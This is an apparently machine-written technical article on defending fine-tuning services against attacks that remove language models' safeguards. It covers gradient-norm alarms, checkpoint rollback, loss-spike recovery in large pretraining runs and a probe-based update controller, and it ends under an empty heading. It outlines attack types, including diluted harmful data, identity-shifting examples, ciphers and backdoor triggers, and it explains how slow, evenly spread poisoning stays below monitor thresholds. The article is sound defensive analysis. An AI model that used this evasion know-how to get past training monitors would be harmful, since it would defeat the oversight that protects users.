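# Gradient monitoring and checkpoint rollback as defences against fine-tuning attacks

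## How a fine-tuning attack works and what monitoring and rollback can do

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Companies use it to teach a general language model a house style, a specialist vocabulary or a new language. Several providers sell it as a service. The customer uploads a file of examples, and the provider runs the training and hosts the result. The models on offer are usually aligned, meaning that their developers trained them to refuse harmful requests and follow certain rules. A customer can use the same service to train that behaviour away. A fine-tuning attack is further training on data chosen to remove a model's safeguards or plant unwanted behaviour in it.

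One proposed defence comes from the engineering of large training runs. At every step, the training software computes a gradient, a vector that gives the change in the loss (the model's error on the current examples) for a small change in each weight. An optimizer uses the gradient to update the weights. The defence monitors the gradients for anomalies and, when it detects one, rolls back training by replacing the current state with a checkpoint, a copy saved earlier. Monitoring and rollback add little overhead, since most training software already logs the length of the gradient and saves checkpoints in case of a crash. Detecting attacks is harder, because they differ a good deal in how they affect the gradients.

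### The attacks

The crudest attack uses openly harmful examples, each pairing a dangerous request with a compliant answer, and needs very few of them. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) studies attacks on six public aligned models with 5 to 100 such pairs, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. A content filter on the uploaded file has a fair chance of catching such data, so an attacker has a reason to mix in harmless examples.

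Diluting harmful examples with harmless ones weakens the attack surprisingly little. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, mixed harmful examples into a set of 1,000 ostensibly meant for a harmless text-classification task. With 50 harmful examples in the set, ordinary fine-tuning produced a model that gave unsafe answers to 34.9% of harmful test prompts. With 100, the rate rose to 51.0%, and adding more barely increased it. Accuracy on the harmless task stayed near 94% throughout, so checking only task performance would not have revealed the attack.

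Other attacks contain no harmful examples. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) cites earlier work in which ten examples that gave the model a new, obedient identity were enough to make it answer arbitrary harmful questions. It also describes attacks that write the harmful material in a cipher. Refusals can also weaken without an attacker. *HyperSafe* (2026) cites a case in which entirely benign data raised a model's rate of harmful responses from under 5% to over 40%. Such examples pass the filters, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out, which makes them harder to stop than openly harmful ones.

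A backdoor is behaviour planted in training that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey mostly about image classifiers, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) explain that the poisoned examples all carry the trigger, and the model learns to associate it with the output the attacker wants. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so a general safety test can miss the attack.

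### Who can use the defence

Monitoring and rollback require the training to be run by someone the attacker cannot overrule. They are best suited to a provider that runs fine-tuning jobs for customers. The customer supplies the data, while the provider holds the weights, controls the training loop and decides whether to deploy the result.

A developer who continually trains a model on incoming data is in a similar position. In their position paper, *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who taints a data source for an automated fine-tuning pipeline that deploys new weights without human review. They recommend anomaly scores on the weight changes, including a check for unusually large ones, which is similar to a gradient alarm. The developer can also roll back, since *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression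 Analysis* (2026) notes that a trusted predecessor of each new version remains available.

In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own data and send only their updates to a central server, which combines them into a shared model. The server can't inspect the data, but it can inspect the updates and keep old versions of the shared model.

Monitoring and rollback are useless for a model whose weights are public. As Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, anyone can download open weights, train the model on their own machine and redistribute the result. An attacker who owns the machine will not run the monitor. A company that hands its whole training job to an untrusted contractor has the same problem.

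### The standard alarm

The gradient norm at step t, written g_t, is the length of the gradient: square every component, add the squares and take the root. However many weights the model has, the result is one number per step. A fixed limit on that number works badly because the usual level varies between models and drifts within a run. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), for instance, reports slow growth of the norm over the training of an earlier model. The standard alarm therefore compares each norm with the recent ones:

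z_t = (g_t − m_t) / s_t

Here m_t is a moving average of the earlier norms and s_t is their moving standard deviation. The monitor raises an alarm when z_t exceeds a threshold k. *ZClip* (Kumar, Owen and colleagues, 2025) uses this score to shrink oversized gradients in pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. It computes starting values from 25 norms, then updates the average at each step by giving the old average a weight of 0.97 and the new norm a weight of 0.03. It sets k to 2.5.

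Suppose m_t is 0.80 and s_t is 0.10. A batch with a norm of 0.95 scores 1.5 and passes, while a batch with a norm of 1.20 scores 4.0 and sets off the alarm. If the data has changed permanently, so that the norm stays at 1.20, and the software feeds each new norm into the averages, m_t and s_t both rise. The next two batches score 3.3 and 2.8, and the alarm stops on the fourth, which scores 2.49. Kumar and colleagues feed in a reduced value after a spike, partly to avoid this. With their rule, the alarm in this example lasts ten batches instead of three. Either way, a lasting change registers as a short burst, and a provider who waits to see whether the alarm persists may conclude that the trouble has passed.

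An alarm may miss an attack that begins with the first batch, because its baseline would come from poisoned batches. Yi and colleagues trained in batches of ten, so when 10% of the data was harmful, each batch held one harmful example on average throughout training. A change in the data with no hostile purpose, such as a new language, may well produce the jump that triggers the alarm.

Some gradient norms will exceed the threshold by chance. If norms followed a normal distribution, about 0.6% would exceed a threshold set at k = 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, which is roughly six false alarms in a harmless job of 1,000 steps. These do little damage if the response is to shrink one gradient, but they are intolerable if the response is a rollback. Rollback therefore needs a higher k, which lets small attacks go undetected.

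Kumar and colleagues assume that gradients approximately follow a normal distribution over short windows, but *SPAM* (2025), after experiments with a filter built on that distribution, suggests that it may not capture how gradients really vary. A more robust score replaces the mean and standard deviation with medians, which a few extreme values barely move. *K2-V2* (2025) does this for the training loss. Medians still produce false alarms. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) flagged every norm above five times the median of the preceding 100, and in 32 ordinary training runs of tiny language models this flagged 4,089 of 11,598,336 updates, or about one in 2,800. That is an average of about 128 per run. In *CAST* (2026), a rule with a lower threshold (twice the preceding median) fired once in 4,500 steps under one training method and 422 times under another, so a threshold that suits one training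 recipe may work badly for another.

### Why the norm is a poor measure of change

A provider wants to know how much the model is changing and in what way. The gradient norm does not measure either directly, because two operations transform the gradient before it updates the weights.

Most training software clips gradients by setting a maximum norm c and multiplying any gradient whose norm g_t exceeds c by c / g_t. This reduces the norm to c without changing the gradient's direction. With c at 1, gradients of norm 2 and norm 20 both enter the optimizer with norm 1. A monitor therefore has to measure the norm before clipping, and even then a very large norm doesn't necessarily mean a very large update. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a pretraining run with clipping at 1.0 and a separate alarm for norms above 5 before clipping, which only two batches triggered.

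The other operation is the rescaling in Adam-type optimizers, the usual choice for language models. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and a running average of its square, and it makes the update proportional to the first divided by the square root of the second. If every gradient becomes ten times larger and stays so, the numerator and denominator both end up ten times larger, and the updates return to their old size. With the common decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999 and an otherwise steady gradient, a single batch with ten times the usual gradient makes that step's update only about 1.8 times as large and leaves the next few somewhat enlarged. It matters more for security that small gradients that keep pointing the same way can move a weight just as far as large ones.

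Measuring the total change in the weights instead of the gradient does not reliably detect harmful fine-tuning either. Bao and colleagues tested the size of the weight change as a detector and got an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.74. (AUROC is the probability that a measure ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance.) Their own method, which compares the direction of the change with reference directions, scored between 0.91 and 1.00 in the same tests.

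Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, found much the same with models that became broadly harmful after training on narrow material such as bad financial advice. A detector that used only the overall size of the LoRA update missed 50.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 16.7% of the safe ones. Harmless data also changes a model's weights, sometimes nearly as much as harmful data does. This is strong evidence against relying on update size alone, although a sudden jump in the norm could still be useful alongside other signals.

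### What a rollback needs

To resume training as if the later steps had never happened, a checkpoint has to hold more than the weights:

- the weights themselves, or with LoRA only the added matrices
- the optimizer state, which for Adam means two running averages per weight and a step counter
- the position in the learning-rate schedule
- the position in the data, with the shuffling order and the state of the random-number generators
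- the alarm's own m_t and s_t.

People tend to forget to restore the optimizer state along with the weights. If the software restores old weights but keeps Adam's current running averages of the gradients and their squares, the harmful batches continue to affect the model's updates. At a decay rate of 0.9, about a third of their contribution to the gradient average remains after ten steps. Saving both averages triples the size of a checkpoint if they use the same precision as the weights. This hardly matters for LoRA, whose checkpoints are small, so a provider can keep many from each job.

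Even a complete checkpoint helps only if it predates the attack. A provider running a customer's job always has such a checkpoint, because the job started from the aligned model, but restoring it discards all the fine-tuning the customer paid for. A developer training on a continuous stream has no such natural starting point, and if harmful data has been arriving gradually for weeks, the most recent checkpoints may all contain its effects.

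The alarm must also come before release, but it need not come early in training, because a provider can still discard a finished model it has not released. Across 24 dangerous runs, Nghiem and colleagues' monitor fired before the model's behaviour crossed their danger threshold in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. That is soon enough for a provider who waits for the job to end, but possibly too late for a pipeline that deploys each new version immediately.

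Finally, training must not replay the harmful data. This is difficult because the alarm identifies a step, but the damage may have come from examples scattered over many earlier steps. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) notes that, in repair generally, a provider who detects degraded safety may not know which examples caused it. Skipping the batches around the alarm removes only the examples in those batches. Fine-tuning jobs also commonly pass over the same data several times (ten times in the experiments of Yi and colleagues), so a skipped example comes back in the next pass unless the provider deletes it from the dataset.

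### How to count a detector's errors

Three figures describe how well a detector works. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of attacks that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are attacks. The best monitor that Nghiem and colleagues built, which uses the model's internal activations instead of its gradients, flagged 213 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and 5 of 251 safe ones. Its detection rate was therefore 98.2%, its false positive rate was 2.0% and its precision was 97.7% (213 of 218). Precision also depends on how common attacks are, so it would fall sharply at a service where nearly every job is harmless.

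Papers report false positive rates per step, per checkpoint or per job, and these rates are not comparable. At a false positive rate of 0.1% per step, a harmless job with 1,000 independent steps has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, and therefore of at least one needless rollback.

### Has anyone tested the combination?

Searches of the preprint literature up to October 2026 found no experiment in which a gradient alarm triggers an automatic rollback against harmful fine-tuning of a language model. An unpublished test inside a company is quite possible.

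Several published defences come close to an alarm that triggers rollback during fine-tuning. *SafeGrad* checks at each step whether the customer's gradient opposes one computed on safety examples, and if so removes the opposing part. *Antibody* (2026) reduces the weight of harmful examples within each batch, and *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) uses a running estimate of safety risk to constrain the updates. All three adjust training as it proceeds and do not return the model to an earlier state. *SLDR* (2026) describes a gradient-guided method that does roll weights back, but only after fine-tuning has finished and without an alarm to trigger it. The monitor of Nghiem and colleagues comes closest to an alarm during the run. When it flags a checkpoint, the flag is meant to prompt a fuller test of the model's behaviour, and a person still has to decide what to do with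 the weights.

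## Rolling back after loss spikes in large pretraining runs

Engineers already use automatic monitoring and rollback in pretraining to guard against accidents rather than attacks. A loss spike, a sudden jump in the training loss, may pass within a step or badly damage the model. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes during training, describes how Chowdhery and colleagues handled roughly 20 spikes while training PaLM, a 2022 model with 540 billion weights. Each time, they went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and, according to their own paper, skipped roughly 200 to 500 batches, covering the data from before and during the spike. The engineers who trained OPT, another early large model, lowered the learning rate (the factor that scales each update) before restarting.

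### A monitor on the training loss

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a recent version of this practice in unusual detail. It covers six open language models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest, with 375 billion weights, trained for 450,000 steps in two phases, and the software saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps.

Every 30 minutes, a monitor checks the losses from the last 35 minutes. If ten consecutive losses all exceed 0.97 and at least one exceeds 1.2, it triggers a rollback, and the software relaunches training from the last checkpoint at or before the first flagged step. Late in the first phase, the loss was usually about 0.9. Requiring all ten losses to be high excludes isolated noisy steps, and the 1.2 limit excludes stretches where the loss is only slightly raised. A looser test, with five steps and limits of 0.95 and 0.99, only notifies the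 engineers.

The same team had used this two-part test for *K2-V2*, an earlier model with 70 billion weights. There the software chose a checkpoint by rounding the step at which it detected the spike down to a multiple of the checkpoint interval. If a spike begins just before a checkpoint, this can select one saved after the spike began. Suppose the interval is 250 steps, a spike begins at step 745 and the test needs ten high losses. The software detects the spike at step 754 and rounds down to step 750, which is inside the spike. Rounding down from the first flagged step, 745, gives step 500.

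### How often the flagship went back

The team counted spikes afterwards using a median-based z-score of the loss. A spike episode starts when the score exceeds 5 and ends once it has stayed below 2 for three steps. Some episodes occurred on the accepted trajectory (the chain of checkpoints that led to the final model) and others on erased branches (stretches of training that the team abandoned by resuming from an earlier checkpoint).

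| Run | Steps | Episodes on accepted trajectory | Episodes on erased branches | Deeper rollbacks | Deepest (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 4,217 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 3,761 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 2,072 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 2,747 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 22,124 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 453 |
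| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 6,005 |

The standard response to a loss spike was to resume from the latest checkpoint. In the table, a deeper rollback is one that went back more than 250 steps. The flagship needed 40 deeper rollbacks, 35 of which followed a spike episode. The deepest discarded 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens (word fragments), which is 2% of the first phase of training.

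The 184 erased episodes in that phase include repeats, because a spike that recurs in a replay is counted again. The 3.7B model, by contrast, finished with 225 episodes in its accepted history and only one deeper rollback, so most spikes evidently don't require one.

### Narrow and wide spikes

Lasting harm from a spike seems to depend more on its duration than on its height. Half of the flagship's accepted episodes in phase 1 lasted four steps or fewer, although the median episode peaked at a z-score of about 17. One spike raised the loss from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, and training continued unaffected. A much longer spike began at step 84,114. The loss climbed from about 0.9 to 5.4, stayed above 2 for 151 steps, and was still elevated when the team abandoned the branch 433 steps after the spike began. Training resumed from step 82,001 and passed the same point without trouble.

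The *K2-V2* team trained through narrow spikes but rolled back after wide ones, because it had found that wide spikes sometimes hurt the model's later performance on tasks. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the Ling Team's account of training a model with 290 billion weights at Ant Group, reports that narrow spikes had minimal impact but wide ones could push benchmark scores close to random guessing.

In *K2-Horizon*, gradient norms gave almost no advance warning of loss spikes. A rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the norm over the preceding ten steps multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9 in the first phase and 1.8 in the second. Rises between 11 and 100 steps earlier had no measurable effect. The team suspects that even the rise in the last ten steps may be part of the spike itself. A gradient alarm might still confirm that something has gone wrong, but these results give little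 reason to expect it to fire early enough to prevent the damage.

### Why a replay can spike again

If the software restores the complete training state and supplies the same batches in the same order, it repeats the same calculations and should hit the same spike, as the flagship did many times.

Near step 199,555 the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and training resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500. Six of the next ten attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those six spiked within a few steps of it. The team then went back to step 196,000, and this time the loss did not spike around step 199,538. New spikes appeared later, including one near step 200,520. The team resumed from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times, but training got past this stretch only after a rollback to step 200,000.

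A plausible reason an earlier checkpoint helps is that large training runs are not exactly repeatable. An exact replay from step 196,000 would eventually arrive at the same state, but in practice processors may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. These differences have little time to grow over 38 steps, but after 3,500 they may be large enough for the model to reach the same batches in a slightly different state, where those batches do no harm.

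This fits the view in *Every FLOP Counts* that spikes often come from particular combinations of data and optimizer state. *COPUS* gives an example. Its software raised the learning rate when it increased the batch size, but Adam's running average of squared gradients still reflected the earlier, smaller batches. The updates were too large for a few steps, and the loss spiked although nothing was wrong with the data.

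Removing the batch at which the loss jumps may therefore achieve little. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) tested this by skipping every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from its recent level and restoring an earlier optimizer state. The spikes came back later in training. The paper concluded that the instability lay in the weights and optimizer state, and that filtering out batches treated only the symptom.

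Faulty data does cause some spikes, however. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traced two early spikes to stretches of data with very little variety, such as a single token repeated throughout a sequence. Later spikes recurred periodically because a sorting step had put duplicate samples at the same position in every portion of the dataset. Removing the duplicates would have been difficult by then, so the team kept training on them. A spike is therefore a reason to inspect the recent data, even though it is only weak evidence that the data is bad.

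*Open-Sora Plan* (2024), which describes an open video-generation model, reports loss spikes that could not be reproduced even with the random seed fixed. It lists communication faults between machines and unusual data among the possible causes. If a temporary hardware fault caused the spike, resuming from the latest checkpoint should be enough.

If the spike repeats, the batches, their order, the learning rate or the starting checkpoint has to change before the next attempt. Some indirect evidence supports lowering the learning rate. In the 0.9B model of *K2-Horizon*, the only one whose learning rate declined during pretraining, 91% of spike episodes fell in the first 40% of the run, compared with between 43% and 67% in the other runs. The team thinks the constant high rate in those runs is a likely reason for the difference, but did not test this by training the same model with both a constant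 and a declining rate.

### Skipping an update or rewinding

Skipping an update takes much less compute than rewinding to a checkpoint, if the software detects the problem before it updates the weights. In the procedure from *Every FLOP Counts*, the software skips the update and reinserts the batch's data at random points later in training. If the spike persists, the software temporarily lowers the learning rate. The Ling Team reports no wide spikes after combining this procedure with several other stabilising measures, so it is unclear how much skipping contributed.

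*Open-Sora Plan* discards less, dropping only the gradients from devices with unusually large norms. In distributed training, each device computes a gradient on its own portion of the batch, and the software then averages the gradients. Before averaging, the software compares each device's gradient norm with a moving average of the largest norm across all devices. If a norm is more than three moving standard deviations above that average, the software sets that device's gradient to zero and multiplies each of the others by N/M, where N is the number of devices and M is the number still contributing. With 256 devices and one exclusion, the factor is 256/255. The software then updates the moving averages using only the largest remaining norm, so the outlier doesn't raise the limit.

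The developers had already tried ordinary gradient clipping, a different Adam setting and a lower learning rate, without success. Their evidence for the new rule is a log of one anomaly near step 75,600, where the rule removed a device's gradient and the loss stayed smooth. The idea could help against attacks because it narrows the search for suspicious data. In one stage of the project, 256 devices shared batches of 1,024 samples, so flagging one device would have narrowed the search to about four samples.

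Skipping leaves earlier updates in place, so only a rewind can undo an attack that has already been changing the model for hundreds of steps.

### What carries over to attacks

The restoration system could serve a defence against fine-tuning attacks with few changes. The flagship's training shows that frequent checkpoints and automatic relaunching are practical even for a very large model. However, storage limits how precisely a team can rewind if it discovers an attack late. To save space, the *K2-Horizon* team deleted most older checkpoints, usually keeping one every 5,000 steps. Rolling back an attack discovered weeks later might therefore discard up to 5,000 steps of harmless training as well as the steps the attack affected.

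Detecting loss spikes is a poor way to catch fine-tuning attacks, because a successful attack need not cause a sudden, large failure. A model's loss on a harmful dataset falls as it learns to give the answers in that dataset. Even if the first harmful batches have a high loss, a test that requires ten bad steps in a row will miss a short burst. Some of the attacks described earlier need only ten examples, which could all fit in one small batch.

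A model's behaviour can also change a great deal while its loss looks normal. During a later stage of training, the 3.7B model's scores on MMLU-Pro and GSM8K, tests of knowledge and mathematics, fell by about 28 and 15 percentage points with no loss spike. Both had recovered by the next evaluation. This was not an attack, and the cause is unclear, but a monitor that tracks only the training loss could not have detected it.

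Regular tests of behaviour would be more informative. In *Every FLOP Counts*, the Ling Team reports abnormal benchmark results after training on certain stretches of data. The team labelled both the test questions and the training data by ability, so a drop in one ability pointed to the data that might have caused it. A provider could similarly track refusals of harmful requests, although an attacker's data may carry no obvious label.

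Harmless changes to the data can look like accidents. The flagship's loss averaged 0.88 at the end of phase 1 and 1.10 over the first 100 steps of phase 2, after the team changed the data mixture. The team also reset the optimizer state and the learning rate at that point, which may account for part of the rise. The loss was still 0.98 at the end of phase 2. If the limits had stayed at 0.97 and 1.2, an average step in that phase would have exceeded the lower limit, and only the upper one could have been used to distinguish a healthy run from a failing one. The team acknowledges that the thresholds need retuning when the normal loss changes. The rule in *Open-Sora Plan* adapts to gradual changes, but a shift that pushed every device over its limit at once would leave no gradients to average, and N/M would be undefined.

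False alarms are more likely in fine-tuning because it deliberately changes the training data. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found a large loss spike in the first few steps of ordinary fine-tuning in all its settings. Higher learning rates made the spike larger but lowered the final loss. A provider that rolled back at every such spike would interrupt good jobs at the start.

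Repeated rollbacks also need someone to interpret them. The *K2-Horizon* team deliberately lets its monitor keep resuming from the same checkpoint, so that an engineer can see from the repeated failures that the checkpoint needs attention and decide how far back to go. That is reasonable for one enormous run with a dedicated team, but a service with thousands of small customer jobs would need an automatic rule.

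Replay also poses a different problem when the cause is an attack. After an accidental spike, the team wants to get through the same data without another one, and a slightly different starting state may be enough. Harmful examples can teach the model the same behaviour from any checkpoint that precedes them, so replaying them without a spike still completes the attack. Putting skipped data back later, as the Ling Team does, would return the harmful examples to training. Even if the provider deletes the examples it finds, a normal loss curve afterwards is not evidence that it found them all.

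## A controller that accepts or rejects each training update

The pretraining teams let the optimizer change the weights and looked for damage afterwards. A stricter method tests every update before keeping it. *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (Barak Or, 2026) describes a program that does this, called a runtime stability controller. The paper is a company preprint without peer review, and it concerns accidents in training, not attacks. But the controller combines an alarm with automatic restoration, and it comes with a mathematical guarantee.

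### How the controller works

The controller relies on a probe set, a small fixed set of examples on which the model never trains. In this case there are 16. Write y(θ) for the model's loss on the probe set when its weights are θ. The controller also keeps a reference value r_t, which is a moving average of the probe losses it has accepted, and a snapshot of the weights and optimizer state. At the start, r_0 is y(θ_0), the probe loss of the untouched model. Each step then runs as follows:

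1. The optimizer computes a gradient from a batch and proposes new weights.
2. The controller measures the probe loss of the proposed weights and subtracts the reference: v_t = y(proposed weights) − r_t.
3. If v_t is at most a tolerance ε, the controller accepts the proposal and saves it as the new snapshot. It also updates the reference to r_{t+1} = (1 − α) r_t + α y(new weights), where α is a number between 0 and 1.
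4. If v_t is greater than ε, the controller restores the weights and the optimizer state from the snapshot and leaves the reference alone.

The paper gives no values for α and ε, so this example uses α = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, and the reference starts at 1.00. A proposal with a probe loss of 1.20 gives v_t = 0.20, so the controller accepts it and the reference rises to 1.02. If the next proposal has a probe loss of 1.60, v_t is 0.58, so the controller rejects it and returns to the state with a probe loss of 1.20.

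After a rejection, the algorithm moves on to the next batch without rewinding the data, so a false alarm skips one batch and has little effect on training. But the controller keeps a single snapshot, of the last accepted state, so it can undo only one update. If it accepts a harmful update, it overwrites its only copy of the model from before the harm.

### Why the optimizer state has to go back too

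The first version of the paper proved recovery only for the weights, although its algorithm also restored the optimizer state. The revised version proves recovery for both, assuming that the software can restore them exactly. A small calculation shows how much damage a partial restoration can do.

Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient. Both start at zero, which makes them too small early in training. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) describes how the optimizer corrects for this by dividing each average by 1 − β^t, where β is the average's decay rate and t is the number of steps taken. At step 120, the divisor is almost exactly 1 for the gradient average, with its usual decay rate of 0.9, and about 0.11 for the squared gradient average, with its usual rate of 0.999.

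Suppose a weight's gradient has been a steady 1, so that each update moves it by one learning rate. At step 120 a faulty batch produces a gradient of −300. The controller rejects the update and restores the weight, but doesn't restore Adam's averages. The average gradient is now −29.1 instead of 1. Even if every later batch is normal, the next 32 updates move the weight the wrong way, by a total of about eight ordinary steps. The average squared gradient recovers much more slowly, so at step 250 each update is still only about a twentieth of its usual size.

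*SPAM* found a similar pattern in a simulation with noisy gradients that averaged 0.1. After a single gradient of 10, the average gradient took about 50 steps to recover, and the effect on the average squared gradient lasted more than 200 steps. The paper's optimizer resets both averages at regular intervals and then raises the learning rate gradually over 150 steps. A reset would also remove a rejected gradient from the averages, but it would discard the harmless history that a snapshot preserves.

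Patitucci and Mokhtari (2026), in *Adaptive Optimization via Momentum on Variance-Normalized Gradients*, prove that the lingering push from a single gradient spike is bounded in Adam, however large the spike, if the decay rate of the average squared gradient exceeds the square of the average gradient's decay rate. The common settings of 0.999 and 0.9 meet this condition and limit each update to about 7.3 times the learning rate. If the average squared gradient fades too quickly by comparison, it can return to normal while the average gradient still contains much of the spike, and larger spikes can then produce larger updates.

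### The test

The controller's test used two small models. One was ResNet-18, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. The other was a Transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that learned to predict the next character in a text made of one repeated phrase. Each run lasted 250 steps. From step 120, the software multiplied the gradients by 300 for ten steps. Each experiment had 20 runs with different random seeds, and the runs with and without the controller used the same starting weights and batch order.

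The classifier's probe loss peaked lower and returned to its earlier level sooner with the controller than without it. Without the controller, the loss jumped and then fell slowly, at a rate that varied a lot between runs. The alarm went off at step 120, the first faulty step. Results for the Transformer were similar.

These results are weak evidence of how the controller would handle a difficult case. The fault changed only the scale of the gradients, and ordinary gradient clipping would have removed most of it before it reached the optimizer. The reported comparisons are with an unprotected run and a rollback triggered by training loss, so they don't show whether the controller does better than clipping. Both models also trained with AdamW, a close relative of Adam, which rescales updates and so kept them from growing 300-fold. The unprotected runs may have recovered slowly partly because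 AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients. In the single-weight example, ten consecutive gradients of 300 would leave the updates at about a sixtieth of their usual size at step 250.

The evidence on false alarms is also thin. In one place Or writes that the probe caused no false positives in normal training, and in another that rollbacks were rare outside the faulty window, but he gives no count. The two sets of 20 runs contain 9,600 undisturbed steps. If those steps were independent, zero false alarms among them would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one in 3,200. At that rate, a harmless job of 1,000 steps would have a 27% chance of at least one false alarm. A provider could tolerate this, since each false alarm would lose only a single batch.

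### Why not use the training loss?

The controller uses the same probe examples at every step, so its measurements don't vary with the difficulty of the training batch. The paper argues that the training loss does vary this way, because it comes from the same batch that produced the update. Using the training loss as the trigger would take less extra computation, since the software calculates it anyway. In the experiments, however, a simple rollback rule based on training loss reacted late and often raised false alarms, though the paper again gives no rates.

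The delay occurs because training software normally computes the loss on a batch before it updates the weights, so a bad update first affects the loss on the next batch. The controller instead tests the proposed weights directly. A probe is also better for detecting fine-tuning attacks, because a well-chosen probe loss should rise even while the training loss falls.

### What the guarantee allows

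By the acceptance rule, every accepted state has a probe loss of at most r_t + ε. From this the paper derives a bound for the whole run:

y(θ_{t+1}) ≤ y(θ_0) + (t + 1) ε

The bound grows with every step, so with ε = 0.5 it allows the probe loss to rise by 50 in 100 steps. For comparison, a classifier that gives each of ten classes the same probability has a loss of 2.3.

The true limit is lower, and it follows from the same rule. An accepted state is at most ε above the reference, so accepting it raises the reference by at most αε. After t steps the reference is at most y(θ_0) + tαε, and the next accepted state is at most ε above that:

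y(θ_{t+1}) ≤ y(θ_0) + (1 + αt) ε

With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the largest possible rise over the first 100 steps is 5.45.

A slow, steady rise can get close to that limit without triggering a single rejection. Suppose the probe loss rises by d at every step. After each acceptance the reference closes a fraction α of the gap, and the next step adds d, so

v_{t+1} = (1 − α) v_t + d

The gap starts at d and rises towards d/α but never reaches it. The controller therefore never rejects an update if d is at most αε, which is 0.05 per step with the illustrative values. At that rate, the gap is 0.05 at the first step, 0.33 at the tenth and 0.44 at the twentieth, and it always stays below 0.5. The controller accepts all of the first 100 updates, although together they raise the probe loss by 5.

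So the guarantee limits how fast the model can deteriorate on the probe set, but not how much it can deteriorate in total. This is adequate for a sudden numerical fault but poorly suited to fine-tuning attacks, because poisoned examples spread evenly through a dataset would tend to change the model slightly at each step.

Reducing α or ε lowers the permitted speed, but a small ε makes the controller reject ordinary fluctuations, and a small α makes the reference slow to follow improvement. If the probe loss is falling by 0.005 per step and α is 0.01, the reference settles about 0.5 above the current loss. The loss then has to jump by nearly 1.0 before v_t exceeds a tolerance of 0.5.

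### A fixed reference or a running total

One remedy is to compare each proposal with the starting model and reject any whose probe loss exceeds y(θ_0) + B, where B is a fixed allowance. A series of small increases then counts towards the same limit as one large increase. This suits a provider that fine-tunes an aligned model, because the provider trusts the starting point and wants to preserve the model's refusals. It suits a newly initialised model less well, because the starting loss is so high that the limit would be useless once training had made progress. The lowest probe loss so far would be a better reference in that case.

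A fixed limit can halt a legitimate job. If fine-tuning on a new language would permanently raise the probe loss by more than B, the controller will keep rejecting proposed updates once the model reaches the limit. Someone then has to decide whether the change is benign.

The other remedy adds up small changes until they amount to something. Factories have used such cumulative-sum tests since the 1950s to notice when a machine is slowly drifting out of adjustment. Applied to the probe loss, the running total would be

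C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + d_t − k)

where d_t is the change in probe loss at step t and k is the rise per step that the provider is willing to ignore. The alarm sounds when C_t exceeds a limit h. With k = 0.01 and h = 0.5, the steady rise of 0.05 that passed unnoticed before adds 0.04 to the total at each step. The alarm sounds at step 13, when the probe loss has risen by 0.65.

A rise of 0.01 per step would still go undetected, so this version also limits how fast the probe loss can rise, though more strictly. With k = 0, the total is the rise since the lowest probe loss so far, so the test sets a fixed limit above that value.

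The running total also suggests how far to rewind. The last step where it was zero is an estimate of when the rise began, so the provider would restore a checkpoint from that step or earlier. The controller would therefore have to keep several old checkpoints instead of one. The paper tests neither remedy, although it lists adaptive thresholds and other measurements as future work.

### Damage outside the probe set

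Even a perfect test of the probe loss cannot detect harm that the probe examples do not measure. If the 16 examples came from the customer's task, an attack could leave their loss unchanged, just as attacks left task accuracy almost unchanged in Yi and colleagues' experiments.

To detect a decline in safety, a probe set would have to pair harmful requests with refusals. The model's loss on these pairs should rise as it becomes less likely to refuse. The loss could also rise because the model has learned to refuse in different words or another language, which would cause false alarms. Sixteen requests cover few kinds of harm, and none would contain a backdoor's secret trigger. An attacker who guessed the probe topics might also choose data that preserves the model's behaviour on them.

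A larger probe set takes more computation. If the controller runs the probe every q steps, the extra computation as a share of normal training is that of one probe divided by that of q training steps. The classifier trained on batches of 128, so a probe of 16 examples at every step adds about 4% and a probe of 160 adds about 42%, assuming that the backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes twice as much computation as running the model forward.

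Running the larger probe only every tenth step brings the overhead back to about 4%. Ten updates then take effect between tests, so the snapshot has to come from the last tested state rather than the previous step. Some continual-learning systems test even less often, once after each task, and undo all of that task's updates if the result is bad.

### Holding back suspect batches

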